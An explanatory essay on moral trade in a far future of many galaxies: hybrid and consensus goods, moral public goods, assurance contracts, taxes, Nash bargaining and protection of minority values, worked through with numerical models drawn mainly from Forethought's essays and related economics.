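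The 1/N baseline is also too low if groups see some value in one another's favourite uses of the galaxies. Suppose each of the hundred groups thinks the others' favourite uses are, on average, 5 per cent as good as its own. If they divide the galaxies equally, each scores 0.01 from its own share and nearly 0.05 from everyone else's, or about 0.06 in total. A hybrid worth 0.05 to each group would then leave them all worse off than dividing the galaxies. So if values are less fragile than the pessimists think, people get more from a plural future but have less to gain from trading in it.

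### Which values combine well

Forethought calls two views "resource-compatible" if the same resources can almost fully satisfy both, even when one view's best use of them is mostly worthless to the other. Compatibility is different from similarity. If Annie and Bob, who worship different gods, each see no value in worship of the other's god, then alternating between the gods gives each of them half of what they want, which is no better than dividing the temples. If Annie builds her temples in a forest that Claudia, the environmentalist, wants to protect, both might get 90 per cent of what they want. Forethought suggests that Annie and Bob's problem may be a "narcissism of small differences", since they care about the same part of the world but want incompatible things done with it. People with similar views can still both do well if each sees most of the value in the other's preferred outcome.

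Groups that disagree on one issue can also trade well because they agree on another. Tomasik illustrates this with two groups whose values conflict on one dimension and align on a second. The group that cares more about the shared dimension accepts some loss on the disputed one to compensate the other group. Forethought gives the example of digital minds, where a minority that cares a great deal about their welfare can bargain for a considerable improvement if most people care little about it and improving it requires little sacrifice from them.

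How good a hybrid can be also depends on how value is spread across the possible uses of a galaxy. The forum post *Fat Tails Discourage Compromise* looks at options that vary in two qualities. If both qualities are normally distributed, a good compromise can offer much of each. If both are lognormal, so that a few options are far better than the rest, it is better to pursue only one quality.

As a rough calculation, suppose there are a million possible uses of a galaxy and two groups rate them in unrelated ways. About one use will be in the top thousandth on both lists, since a thousandth of a thousandth is a millionth. If value follows a bell curve, with the average use worth nothing, a use at the edge of the top thousandth is worth about 65 per cent as much as a group's favourite. Two equal groups would both prefer that use in every galaxy to dividing the galaxies equally, which would give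 each group 50 per cent. If the logarithm of value follows a bell curve instead, with a standard deviation of 1, the same use is worth only about 19 per cent of the favourite, and the groups would do better to divide the galaxies. With a standard deviation of 2, it is worth about 4 per cent.

Finding a use that every group rates highly gets harder quickly as the number of groups grows. A hundred groups with unrelated views would have to search about 10^300 ways to arrange a galaxy to find one that ranks in the top thousandth for all of them. There may well be that many, but each group's favourite among them would be far better, by its own standards, than the shared choice.

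Real views are probably related, and engineers would design a hybrid rather than pick one from a random list. The hedonists might find that wise beings are also easy to make blissful. Still, the fat tails that make sole rulers dangerous in Forethought's argument also make good hybrids rare, so an evaluator who fears a stranger's rule for that reason should not expect hybrids to solve the problem. Forethought accepts this conclusion for linear values. It thinks that if people can prevent value-destroying threats, trade would produce a mostly great future on every view it considers except linear ones.

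### Large gains and poor outcomes

The gains from trade are different from the value of the world that results. Forethought separates several quantities, the first of which is the share of possible gains that people realise. Possible gains are what everyone could get if trading were effortless. People may miss some of these gains because they lack the institutions to make deals, or because they refuse deals that they think would improve the world. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of someone who believes that carbon offsets do good but that it is wrong to buy them.

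Realised gains are what people get from the trades they make. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest measuring them by the extra resources each party would have needed to do equally well without trade. In the example of the hundred groups with a hybrid worth 0.05, each group owns 1 per cent of everything and would need 5 per cent to do as well alone. Together they would need four more universes' worth of resources, so the realised gains are enormous, but each group still misses out on 95 per cent of what it wanted.

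An evaluator also has to ask how much of the gain goes to her own view, which is the correct one in Forethought's terms. Suppose her group owns 1 per cent of all resources, and two others own 60 and 39 per cent. The two large groups find a hybrid that each considers 90 per cent as good as its ideal, and make it everywhere they can. Their scores rise from 0.60 and 0.39 to about 0.89 each. If she sees no value in the hybrid, her score stays at 0.01. She could even lose from the trade if the group with 39 per cent had been planning to fill its galaxies with meadows. If she considered meadows a tenth as good as her ideal, she would have scored about 0.05 without the trade.

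She ultimately cares about the final value of the world by her values. This can be high without any gains from trade, if people who share her values own most of the resources to begin with, and it can be low even after a tenfold gain. If she doesn't know which moral view is correct, she has more reason to care about the total gains across all views, since any of them might turn out to be hers.

### What share would altruists start with?

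For someone with linear values and no good hybrids, the final value depends mostly on how much her side owns and how much it can buy from easily satisfied people. Assuming that the correct view is linear and weighs present and future value equally, Forethought roughly guesses that if 1 in N people have altruistic preferences when the bargaining takes place, altruists make up about 10 in N of the people with roughly linear preferences of any kind. If all the altruists have linear preferences, this implies that about a tenth of the population has them.

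Suppose a million people have equal claims. Of these, 100,000 have linear preferences, including 1,000 altruists, and the other 900,000 are easily satisfied. If the easily satisfied people keep almost nothing and those with linear preferences divide the rest equally, the altruists' share rises from 0.1 per cent to 1 per cent. Trade makes the altruists ten times better off, but they still recover only 1 per cent of the best future. To get more than half of everything this way, altruists would have to make up more than 1 in 20 of the population.

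The 1,000 altruists would also have to agree with one another. If they reflected and split into ten equal camps that saw no value in each other's plans, each camp would be back at 0.1 per cent. Forethought is interested in cases where as few as one person in a million holds the correct view and acts on it. By the same guess, those people would end up with one part in 100,000.

Forethought offers the figure of ten without data, as a compromise between two considerations. Few people today have values that extend to distant galaxies, and those who do are unusually likely to be altruists, which would give altruists a large share of the linear group. But great wealth and long reflection might give many more people linear values. If everyone had them, there would be no easily satisfied majority to buy from, and the altruists would keep the 0.1 per cent they started with.

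### Would wealth make people more generous?

There is a simple argument that people would spend a larger share of their money on others as they got richer. Most people have both selfish and altruistic preferences, and the selfish ones are easier to satisfy. Economists can describe such a person with the utility function U(x, y) = f(x) + y, where x is what she spends on herself and y is what she spends on others. Each extra unit of x adds less utility than the last, while each extra unit of y adds the same amount. Once she is rich enough, she will spend almost every extra dollar on others, even if she cares about them only a little.

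The same arithmetic works if y is something selfish. In a model from Forethought's 2026 essay, a person gets √x units of value from x dollars of basic goods like food and shelter, and 0.025 units from every dollar she spends on simulations of herself. She gains more from the next dollar of basic goods than from a dollar of simulations until she has spent $400 on basic goods. With $300 she buys only basic goods and looks easily satisfied. With $10,000 she spends 96 per cent on the simulations, and with $1 million she spends 99.96 per cent. So someone who behaves like a homesteader today could turn out to be an expander once she is rich, without any change in her values.

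Forethought lists other selfish or ideological wants that might never run out, such as more years of bliss, more galaxies for a collection, or more shrines to one's own image. People might also want more galaxy-sized art installations than a rival has, which no trade can give to both rivals. Wealth therefore gives us good reason to expect slowly diminishing preferences to determine how people use most resources, but much less reason to expect those preferences to be altruistic.

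Billionaires' giving offers some evidence. Forethought estimates that billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6 per cent of that income. The giving figure is an estimate based on a wider group. People with more than $30 million gave about $190 billion in 2022, and billionaires own around a quarter of that group's wealth, so they would have given $40–50 billion if they gave the same share of their wealth as the rest.

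Billionaires could hardly use up their money on themselves, so the 6 per cent is weak evidence that wealth alone doesn't make people altruistic. In a footnote, however, MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that billionaires probably reinvest most of their income, and that charity may be 20–50 per cent of what they actually spend. Some of the reinvested money may go to charity later, some to heirs, and some to keeping control of a company. The 6 per cent also tells us little about people who are a billion times richer, because billionaires today have few ways to buy more life or more copies of themselves, and better technology could offer both.

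People may also give a fixed fraction of their resources, however much they own. Forethought observes that people who learn that some charities do far more good per dollar than they had thought very rarely start giving a much larger part of their income. Such a person behaves as if her selfish and generous parts had bargained over her budget and agreed on a ratio. If everyone gave 6 per cent at every level of wealth, altruistic causes would receive 6 per cent of all resources. This is far more than 1 in 1,000, but an evaluator would recover 0.06 only if everyone gave to the cause she favoured.

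### Would patience do what wealth does not?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2013 that the future would become more altruistic because patient people would gain influence over time. They save more and so grow wealthier, and they may have more children or put more effort into shaping lasting institutions. Over a thousand years, near-term self-interest would lose out to concern about the distant future. Christiano guessed that, with successful bargaining, humanity's mixture of long-term values would be only modestly worse than his own, judged by his own values. He suggested perhaps a factor of 10, which would mean recovering about a tenth of the value, and probably not a factor of 1,000.

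Patient people are not necessarily altruists, however. Forethought notes that someone can care about the distant future for selfish reasons or because of a misguided ideology. Patience also takes time to have an effect, and people may make the most important decisions soon. Trade could speed up the process, since impatient people might trade away their claims to the distant future for little in return, but this would help patient egoists as much as patient altruists.

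In *Should we expect the future to be good?*, Crawford (2024) tests Christiano's argument with a model from evolutionary game theory. A group's share of the population grows at the rate dx/dt = x(f − f̄), where x is its share, f is how fast its values spread, and f̄ is the average across the population. Suppose 1 per cent of people care about the long term and have values like Christiano's, and their values spread 50 per cent faster per year than those of people who care only about the short term. The long-term group grows to 10 per cent of the population within five years and 60 per cent within ten. If it keeps this advantage, its share eventually approaches 100 per cent.

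Crawford then adds fanatics, who also care about the long term but want something Christiano would hate. They begin as only 0.2 per cent of the population, but their values spread 20 per cent faster than those of Christiano's allies. The allies grow to just over a fifth of the population, then decline as the fanatics take over. Crawford thinks it rather implausible that one fanatical group would keep such an advantage forever, but equally implausible that Christiano's allies would always spread faster than every fanatical group. The model shows that we can't predict which long-term values will prevail from selection for patience alone. It doesn't show that fanatics will win, because Crawford chose the growth rates for illustration.

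Crawford also doubts that numbers translate directly into influence. People with Christiano's values may reason well and cooperate easily, but fanatics are more willing to seize power and silence their opponents. People who care only about the short term can also have lasting effects, such as by reshaping institutions for their own benefit. They may act more boldly than people who worry about unforeseen consequences and about having the wrong values. Crawford concludes that we should be deeply uncertain whether the future will be good, which seems more reasonable than confidently predicting that altruism will grow or decline.

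Reflection could also push people towards linear values for a more theoretical reason. Forethought points to a result in population ethics, which studies how to compare futures with different numbers of people. Given some standard assumptions, only views that are linear in population size make the value of doing good here independent of how much good exists in distant galaxies or existed in the distant past. Many people would find it odd if the value of helping someone today depended on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Those who followed that intuition to its conclusion would adopt linear values and become harder to trade with, even though they had reasoned carefully and cared about others.

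MacAskill, however, thinks he is much more likely to end up with strong preferences about the whole cosmos if many different beings would reach the same moral view, and with preferences closer to today's common sense if almost none would. If other people are like him, lasting disagreement would tend to come with values that are easy to satisfy, and a few galaxies each could give most people nearly everything they wanted. The outcome would be worst for the evaluator if people disagreed permanently and all wanted as much as possible. If only one person in a thousand shared her values in that world, and no good hybrid existed, bargaining would leave her with about a thousandth of what she hoped for.

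## Can people with different priorities jointly pay for what they all value a little?

Even people who permanently disagree about what matters most might all care slightly about something else. In a 2026 Forethought essay on moral public goods, MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Mia Taylor give the example of a million people who each own one distant galaxy. Each person most wants to fill her galaxy with a private project, such as simulations of herself, and sees no value in anyone else's project. But they all place a little value on new civilisations of happy, flourishing people, whoever creates them. The essay calls what everyone values "consensium".

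Suppose a million owners each have one galaxy, and each values her private project a thousand times as much as consensium. If a galaxy of her own project is worth 1 to her, a galaxy of consensium is worth 0.001. An owner who switches to consensium alone gives up 1 and gains 0.001, so no one switches alone. If all the owners switch together, each still gives up 1 but gets a million galaxies of consensium, which are worth 1,000 to her. Each owner ends up a thousand times better off by her own values, without changing her priorities.

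The private projects are idiosyncratic goods, meaning that only one person or a small group values each of them. Consensium is a consensus good, which nearly everyone values at least a little for its own sake. It is also a moral public good, because everyone who values it benefits no matter who pays for it.

### An old problem about charity

Milton Friedman described the same problem in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), in a passage that Forethought quotes. The sight of poverty distressed him, and he benefited from its relief equally "whether I or someone else pays". He thought everyone might be willing to contribute if everyone else did. Public pressure could be enough to make this happen in a small community, but it would be much harder in a large, impersonal one.

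Christiano (2020) gave such goods their name in *Moral public goods*. He imagines a kingdom with a million peasants and a thousand nobles, each noble 10,000 times as rich as a peasant. Suppose that welfare rises with the logarithm of income, and that each noble cares as much about himself as about all the peasants combined. A coin then adds 10,000 times as much to a peasant's welfare as to a noble's. But each noble cares a million times less about any one peasant than about himself, so if he alone gives away a coin, he loses 100 times what he gains by his own values. If every noble gives a coin, each still loses only one, but the peasants receive a thousand, so each noble gains ten times what he loses. On these assumptions, each noble would most prefer a tax of about 45 per cent, with the proceeds shared equally, and would prefer any rate up to 90 per cent to no tax.

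In *Moral public goods*, the nobles are charitable enough to support redistribution but not to make gifts. A wide range of attitudes fits this description, although one commenter suspected that the example was contrived. The nobles would start giving on their own only if they cared 100 times as much about the peasants as the example assumes, and they would oppose every tax only if they cared less than a tenth as much. That range spans a factor of 1,000, which is the number of nobles. For the million galaxy owners, it spans a factor of a million, so their example needs much less fine-tuning.

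### Why linear values suit this kind of deal

People with linear values find it hard to trade through hybrid goods, because each wants a design close to her own ideal. A consensus good can be much further from anyone's ideal, because with a million participants it only has to be worth more than a millionth as much to each person as her private project. All the owners build the same thing, so nobody has to work out how to combine a million value systems in one galaxy. With linear values, the gains also don't shrink as more is built, because the millionth galaxy of the consensus good is worth as much to each owner as the first.

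The arithmetic is still the same as for a hybrid good, however. Consensium is worth h = 0.001 to each of N = 1,000,000 parties, so it multiplies everyone's score by h × N, or 1,000. An owner would get the highest possible score, 1,000,000, if her own project filled every galaxy. The deal raises her score from a millionth of that maximum to a thousandth.

Forethought points out that the deal depends on partial agreement. People whose values converged completely would already be spending everything on the same goals, while people whose values had nothing in common would have no consensus good to pay for.

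### Ten billion people and $100 trillion

Forethought's larger model adds consensium to the example of a person who divides her money between basic goods and simulations of herself. Ten billion people share $100 trillion, and each person's utility is

u = √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g,

where x is her spending on basics, y is her spending on simulations, and g is what everyone together spends on consensium. She values a dollar of simulations five billion times as much as a dollar of consensium.

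If one person rules and owns everything, he still spends only $400 on basics and the rest on simulations. He spends nothing on consensium, because a dollar spent on it adds only five trillionths of a unit.

If ten billion people have $10,000 each and act separately, each person spends $400 on basics and $9,600 on simulations and gets a utility of 20 + 240 = 260.

If they can all bind themselves to a common policy, each dollar that one person gives to consensium comes with a dollar from each of the others. She gives up $1 and gets $10 billion of consensium, which is worth 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁻¹² = 0.05 to her. That is twice what a dollar of simulations adds, so she stops buying simulations. An extra dollar of basics adds 1/(2√x), which is 0.05 when x is 100, so she also cuts her spending on basics to $100. The remaining $9,900 goes to consensium, and her utility is 10 + 495 = 505.

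| Who decides | Basics | Simulations | Consensium | Utility of each decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sole ruler | $400 | almost $100 trillion | $0 | about 2.5 trillion |
| Ten billion people, uncoordinated | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 | 260 |
| Ten billion people, coordinated | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion | 505 |

An evaluator who cares only about consensium would score the first two worlds at 0 and the third at 0.99, so by her values coordination recovers almost everything. One of the ten billion, judging by everything she wants, would score the third world at only about 0.0000000002, because ruling alone would have given her five billion times as much. Without coordination, her score would have been about 0.0000000001.

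Both scores are correct, so a claim that bargaining "recovers 99 per cent of the value" means little until we know whose values it refers to. Many people would probably not count a universe full of simulations of themselves as a better world, even if they would choose it. If they score futures only by what they think makes a world good, and not by what they want for themselves, their scores will be much closer to 0.99.

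In this model, 505 is the highest utility that all ten billion people can have at once, so the tiny score also doesn't mean that they bargained badly. If they held a fair lottery for control of everything, each would have one chance in ten billion of getting 2.5 trillion, an expected value of 250. Acting separately gives them slightly more than that, and coordinating gives them about twice as much.

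### How many people must share power?

Consensium is worth buying only if the number of people who coordinate, multiplied by 5 × 10⁻¹², is more than 0.025, which takes more than five billion people. With four billion, a coordinated dollar of consensium would be worth 0.02 to each of them, so they would keep buying simulations, as they would without coordination. With six billion, it would be worth 0.03, and they would stop buying simulations altogether. The switch is abrupt because the value of each good is linear in the amount bought.

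The threshold is the ratio of how much people value their private projects to how much they value the consensus good. For the galaxy owners, it is a thousand. Forethought finds ratios of a few thousand or a few million quite plausible and ratios of a few billion somewhat plausible, but these are guesses. A sole ruler has nobody to pool resources with, although Forethought thinks he might still cooperate with distant agents whose decisions resemble his own.

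Large inequalities in wealth can make the deal a bad one for richer people, even when enough people take part. Suppose everyone in the larger model gives the same fraction of her wealth. Someone with more than $20,000, or twice the average, would do better to refuse, because the others would give less than $5 billion for each dollar she gave.

People may also prefer to pool their money with a smaller group, which can leave little or nothing for the good that most people share. Forethought imagines a nationalist who values a dollar spent on simulations of herself at 1, a dollar spent for her nation's benefit at 0.01, and a dollar of consensium at 0.0001. A billion of the world's ten billion people share her nationalism. If she coordinates with them, each dollar she gives is worth 10 million to her (a billion times 0.01). If she coordinates with the whole world on consensium, it is worth only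 1 million. She therefore chooses the nation, and if everyone belongs to a nation of that size and feels the same way, consensium gets nothing. They would fund consensium instead only if each nation had less than 1 per cent of the world's people.

### Why not just sign a contract?

An owner in the first example gets 1,000 if all million owners keep the deal. If she alone keeps her galaxy for her private project, she loses one galaxy of consensium but gets 1,000.999 in total. Each owner would like the others to contribute while she keeps her own galaxy, which economists call the free-rider problem. Providers of some public goods can avoid it by excluding people who don't pay. Harbour fees, for example, may once have paid for lighthouses. But there is no way to deny owners who don't contribute the satisfaction of knowing that a flourishing civilisation exists somewhere.

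Advanced AI could make contracts enforceable, but people would still have to want to sign them. In a 2026 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said that after an analysis led by Taylor, he thought it "really quite unclear" that superintelligence would solve a problem like this, though it would be natural to expect it to, since a deal exists that benefits everyone.

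People could use an assurance contract, in which each person promises to pay only if enough others promise too. If the contract requires everyone who values consensium to sign, nobody can free-ride, because a single refusal cancels it. But then one stubborn person, or one whose wishes the organisers misjudged, can block the project. A threshold of 90 per cent avoids this problem but would again tempt people to let others pay.

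Forethought models a contract of this kind. Everyone decides whether to sign without knowing what the others will do. If at least 90 per cent sign, each signer pays $1 towards consensium, and if fewer sign, nobody pays. Suppose there are 1,000 people, and each values a dollar spent on consensium at 1 per cent of a dollar spent on themselves. If the contract succeeds, it buys at least $900 of consensium, which is worth at least $9 to each person. But they can't all be expected to sign, because if everyone else signed, any one of them could keep their dollar and the contract would still succeed. In the equilibrium where everyone has the same nonzero chance of signing, that chance is about 89.5 per cent, and the contract succeeds only a third of the time.

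In a larger population, one signature is even less likely to matter. Suppose there are 100 million people and success is worth $900 to each. The number of signatures will vary by about 3,000 through chance. Even when success is as likely as failure, any one signature has only about a 1 in 7,500 chance of deciding the outcome. Signing therefore gains a person about 12 cents on average but costs her about 50 cents, because she pays a dollar if the contract succeeds, which happens half the time. People become less willing to sign, until the contract nearly always fails. Forethought puts its chance of success at 0.001 per cent, though solving the model's equation gives about 0.1 per cent. If success were worth $90,000 to each person, the chance would be 99 per cent.

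By the same equation, the million galaxy owners would succeed with a contract like this about four times in five, because each stands to gain about 900 times what she contributes. The ten billion people in the larger model would each gain only 1.8 times what they contribute. Each would sign with a probability of about 80 per cent, and with so many people, the share who sign would almost never reach 90 per cent. Voluntary deals can therefore work when the gains are enormous, but they may fail when the gains are smaller, even if still good.

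Other designs have similar weaknesses. The economist Alex Tabarrok invented the dominant assurance contract in 1998, which gives signers a small payment if the contract fails. *The Economics of the Asteroid Deflection Problem*, a forum post, recommends the idea but says that nobody uses it. Forethought doubts that it would help much, because the payment doesn't stop people from free-riding in the hope that the contract will succeed without them. Quadratic funding attracts donors by matching their gifts, but someone has to provide the matching money. Forethought also cites a 2010 proof by Saijo and Yamato that no voluntary, single-round mechanism of certain kinds can guarantee that everyone will contribute to a good that nobody can be excluded from. Forethought has looked less closely at mechanisms with several rounds, where people can see who paid before, so a better design may exist.

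### Changing one's values to avoid paying

Unanimous contracts are fragile because people are unpredictable. If AI made everyone perfectly rational and their values easy to read, an organiser could offer the contract to exactly the people who would gain from it, and all of them would sign. But someone who expected such an offer could alter her values beforehand so that she no longer cared about consensium. The organiser would see that she had no reason to sign and would leave her out, and the others would pay for something she used to value. Everyone would have the same incentive, so they might all remove the one value they had in common.

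The organiser could respond by promising in advance to include in the deal everyone who had ever cared about the good. Someone who edited her values would then refuse to sign, and the deal would fail, leaving her worse off by her original values. This works only if the organiser can check the history of people's values and commits before they edit them. Forethought expects a race between organisers and potential free-riders to commit first, and thinks there may be no solution.

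Self-editing would also undermine the case for letting people reflect before they bargain. They might reach a shared value after long thought, then remove it because it had become expensive to hold.

### The case for taxes

A voter who supports a tax must pay it too, so she can't free-ride. In the larger model, each of the ten billion people would vote for a tax that took $9,900 of her $10,000. Forethought therefore favours spreading power widely while keeping one or a few governments that can tax people to fund the consensus goods they vote for. It is pessimistic about a future with millions of independent states, or one where individuals have total control over their own resources. It also considers social pressure, but expects this to work mainly in communities of hundreds or thousands, and to enforce arbitrary customs as readily as useful ones.

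Christiano reached a similar conclusion about the present in a reply to the economist David Friedman, who had argued that donations can help the poor just as well as taxes. Christiano replied that coercion is an "active ingredient" in how states feed the hungry. He thought anarchists must either find another way to fund public goods or accept that moral public goods will get too little money.

A tax has less effect if people already give voluntarily. Warr (1982), in *Pareto optimal redistribution and private charity*, showed that donors respond to a small tax for the poor by cutting their own gifts by the same amount. The poor receive nothing extra until the tax is large enough to drive private giving to zero. In Forethought's uncoordinated crowd, nobody gives to consensium, so every dollar of tax adds to it. In Bergstrom, Blume and Varian's *On the Private Provision of Public Goods*, moving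 money between donors leaves the total supply unchanged if the same people keep contributing.

Taxes also take money from people who don't value what they pay for. Christiano was not very worried that the most selfish people would "lose out a little bit", but he was considering tax rates of around 50 per cent. Under the 99 per cent tax in Forethought's model, someone who cared nothing for consensium would be left with $100, and her utility would fall from 260 to 10. Forethought would rather let any group fund the goods its members all value without charging anyone else, but it hasn't found a reliable way to do this.

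### What if people's wants are not linear?

Forethought checked whether coordination and widely shared power would still help if people had other kinds of preferences. In every case it tried, coordination either increased spending on consensus goods or made no difference, but spreading power more widely sometimes reduced that spending.

Suppose everyone gets diminishing returns from both kinds of good, so that u = xᵃ + kgᵇ, where a and b lie between 0 and 1 and k measures how much people care about the consensus good. An uncoordinated crowd spends less on the consensus good than a sole ruler, and a coordinated crowd spends more than either. When a and b are both ½, the ratio of consensus spending to private spending is k²/N for an uncoordinated crowd of N people, k² for a ruler, and k²N for a coordinated crowd. With 10,000 people and k = 0.1, the results are as follows.

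| Who decides | Share of all resources spent on the consensus good |
|---|---|
| 10,000 people, uncoordinated | about one millionth |
| A sole ruler | about 1 per cent |
| 10,000 people, coordinated | about 99 per cent |

The ruler does more for the consensus good than the uncoordinated crowd does because one person's private wants run out sooner than 10,000 people's. Once he has everything he wants for himself, he may as well pay for something he values only a little. Each person in the crowd has a ten-thousandth as much to spend and still has urgent uses for it. An evaluator who cared solely about the consensus good would therefore favor sharing power widely only if she expected people to coordinate.

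If private wants stop completely at some point, a ruler can spend more on the consensus good than even a coordinated crowd. Suppose each person wants one unit of resources for herself, gets nothing from a second, and values each unit of the consensus good at k. If k is so small that even a coordinated crowd would rather meet its private wants first, a ruler with B units spends one on himself and B − 1 on the consensus good. A crowd of N people with the same B units spends N on itself and B − N on the consensus good. With 1,000 people and 2,000 units, the ruler spends 1,999 on the consensus good and the crowd spends 1,000.

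This advantage disappears as people get richer. If the same thousand people had a million units each, they would spend 99.9999 per cent of their resources on the consensus good without needing to coordinate, since they would have nothing else to buy. The ruler's advantage also comes entirely from leaving 999 people with nothing for themselves, which most evaluators would count against him.

Coordination makes no difference if people spend a fixed fraction of their resources on consensus goods, whatever the price. If that fraction is 6 per cent, consensus goods receive 6 per cent of all resources whether one ruler controls them or many people do, and whether or not those people coordinate. Charitable giving today seems to follow this pattern.

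A footnote to the essay adds that the fixed-fraction formula counts only what a person gives herself, not what everyone gives in total. Someone whose values fit this formula cares more about her own giving than about the result, so the consensus good is not really a public good for her. Another commenter on Christiano's post suspected that much charity is like this, and that donors mainly want to see themselves as good people. But many people support welfare payments that they would never fund alone, as we would expect if they cared about the total. It is hard to tell from either pattern how people would behave with galaxies to spend.

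### When the shared good is worthless or cruel

If coordination works as well as it does in the linear model, people's generosity matters little. Someone who values consensium a thousandth as much as her private project and someone who values it half as much both end up giving nearly everything to it. The nature of the consensus good matters much more. People who all felt a slight wish to see wrongdoers suffer could pool their resources for that as easily as for happy civilisations.

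Suppose an evaluator considers other people's simulations of themselves a hundredth as good as the best use of the same resources. She would score the uncoordinated world at about 0.01. If the ten billion people pooled their $99 trillion to keep most of space as nature reserves, and she saw no value in these, her score would fall to about 0. If they paid for excessive punishment, the score would be negative. Forethought gives both examples but doesn't expect such cases to dominate, because most people's values are not directly opposed. That is some reassurance about cruelty but less about waste, because people can spend everything on something she finds worthless without opposing her values.

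The risk of waste is greater if value is fragile. The owners can agree on consensium even if each thinks it only a thousandth as good as her ideal, so their agreement isn't evidence that it comes close to anyone's ideal. Forethought is more hopeful about the case where there are moral facts, because many people might then value whatever is impartially best at least a little. But humans who coordinate only with one another might still fill space with happy human-like minds, even if other kinds of mind could flourish more on the same resources.

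MacAskill has a similar worry about goods that very different civilisations might agree on. Almost any society needs knowledge, growth and survival, and people often come to value useful things for their own sake. These goods could become the consensus even if only good experiences ultimately matter, as he is inclined to think. He would consider a universe devoted to knowledge, growth and survival "a terrible shame", though not terribly bad.

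## How do starting shares and decision rules affect the result?

Victoria and Paul could settle on any donation between $100 and $600, and each would prefer a different figure. Similarly, in a larger bargain, many divisions of the galaxies would make every group better off than no deal, so what each group recovers depends on which division they choose. That choice depends largely on what each group would have without a deal and on whether the groups bargain or vote.

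### The Nash bargaining solution

The mathematician John Nash proposed the best-known answer in 1950. Suppose two parties score an outcome at u₁ and u₂, and would get d₁ and d₂ if the talks failed. The Nash bargaining solution is the feasible outcome that maximises

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂),

as long as neither party ends up below its disagreement point. Each bracket is one party's gain from the deal. Nash proved that only this rule meets four conditions. The parties leave no shared gain unclaimed, and parties in identical positions get identical results. Removing an option they wouldn't have chosen makes no difference, and neither does changing the units in which either party measures value. Because of the last condition, a hedonist can bargain with an environmentalist without anyone deciding how much bliss equals a forest.

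The hedonists and the group that values wisdom each score 1 if their own favourite fills every galaxy, 0 if the other group's does, and 0.9 if the blissful and wise hybrid does. If each group owns half the galaxies, the disagreement point is 0.5 for both. Filling every galaxy with the hybrid gives each group a gain of 0.4, and the product of their gains, 0.16, is the highest they can reach.

Suppose the hedonists own 90 per cent of the galaxies and nothing else changes. If talks fail, they get 0.9 and the wisdom group gets 0.1. The hedonists no longer gain from making the hybrid everywhere, since that gives them the 0.9 they already have, so they need some galaxies for pure bliss. If a fraction t goes to pure bliss and the rest to the hybrid, the hedonists gain 0.1t and the wisdom group gains 0.8 − 0.9t. The product of these gains is largest when t is 4/9, which gives the hedonists about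 0.94 and the wisdom group 0.5. This is five times what the wisdom group would get without a deal, but much less than the 0.9 it would get from an equal start.

Ownership matters here only because it decides what happens without a deal. Suppose instead that failure means a war, which the hedonists would win nine times in ten but which would destroy half the galaxies. The disagreement point falls to 0.45 for them and 0.05 for the wisdom group, and the Nash solution is once again the hybrid everywhere, with 0.9 for each. The hedonists are as strong as before, but a war would destroy so much that they gain nothing extra from their strength. Because the outcome of a deal depends on what happens without one, each side also has a motive to make failure worse for the other, which is how extortion works.

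If there is no hybrid and both groups have linear values, one side can gain a galaxy only if the other loses one, so a 90–10 split stays 90–10.

A view can also shape a trade only if someone with power holds it, which is why Forethought counts concentrated power among the main obstacles to a good future through trade. Suppose one person in a thousand holds the view and chance decides who has power. If ten people share all the power, there is about a 1 per cent chance that any of them holds the view. If 10,000 people share it, at least one of them almost certainly does. The view's average share of power is a thousandth in both cases, so an evaluator with linear values and no good trades would be indifferent between them, but one who could get nearly everything she wants from a small share would much prefer that 10,000 people hold power.

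### Bargaining before and after people get rich

Someone who buys basic goods first and then spends everything else on simulations of herself has quasilinear preferences. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that Nash bargaining could satisfy such people with few resources today, but not once they are very rich.

Suppose Dana gives 99 points out of 100 to health, safety and a very long life, and the last point to owning all the distant galaxies. Half the galaxies would be worth half a point to her. Omar cares only about galaxies and scores 100 if he gets them all. Neither can settle any galaxy without the other's consent.

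Omar can give Dana health, safety and a long life while giving up almost nothing. If they bargain while she still lacks these, both score 0 without a deal. In a deal that gives her a share g of the galaxies, she gains 99 + g and he gains 100(1 − g). The product of these gains is largest when g is 0, so she gets the long life and he gets every galaxy. If they wait until economic growth has given Dana her first 99 points anyway, her disagreement point is 99 and she gains only g from a deal. The product is then largest when g is a half. Waiting lowers Omar's score from 100 to 50 and raises Dana's from 99 to 99.5.

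People with linear values therefore have a reason to bargain early, while others still want things that take few resources to provide. MacAskill and Moorhouse also note that nobody yet knows what they would want after long reflection. People might agree now to follow the results of some widely endorsed way of reflecting, but be much less willing once they had seen them. The same ignorance makes early sales risky, because Dana might sell her claims in exchange for a long life and discover after a thousand years that she badly wants them back.

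### What can a small group with unusual values keep?

Most rich countries ban the distribution of MDMA and psychedelic drugs. MacAskill and Moorhouse use this as an example of a majority forbidding something that it doesn't much value but a minority values highly, and that arguably does little social harm. Few people in the majority wanted the drugs, so the majority loses little from the ban.

Suppose a hundred people own equal numbers of galaxies. Ten of them want above all to fill theirs with a strange kind of ecstatic mind, and each would pay up to $1,000 for permission. The other 90 find the idea faintly distasteful, and each would pay up to $10 to prevent it. In a majority vote, a ban passes by 90 to 10, although it is worth $900 to the winners and costs the losers $10,000. The ban covers the ten people's own galaxies, so their score drops to about 0 even though they own a tenth of everything.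 Their best hope is to trade votes by supporting the others on issues the ten care less about, but this works only if the others need their support. People may also vote for reasons unrelated to the question, such as showing loyalty to their social group.

If rights can be traded and the law starts with a ban, the ten can offer each of the 90 people $20 to lift it, for a total of $1,800, and everyone gains. If the law starts with permission, the 90 would offer at most $900 for a ban, and the ten would refuse. The minds get made either way, as the economist Ronald Coase's reasoning predicts when bargaining costs nothing, but the starting rule determines whether the ten have to pay. If the ten had only $500 between them, they could not buy permission, however much they wanted it. If each of the 90 had a veto, any one of them could hold out for more.

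With a protected right, the ten don't have to pay or persuade anyone. But someone has to write the list of rights before anyone knows which unusual values will matter, and a right that protects harmless eccentrics may also protect cruel people. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), another essay by MacAskill, asks whether the owners of space resources should be free to create beings that suffer terribly, and leaves the question open.

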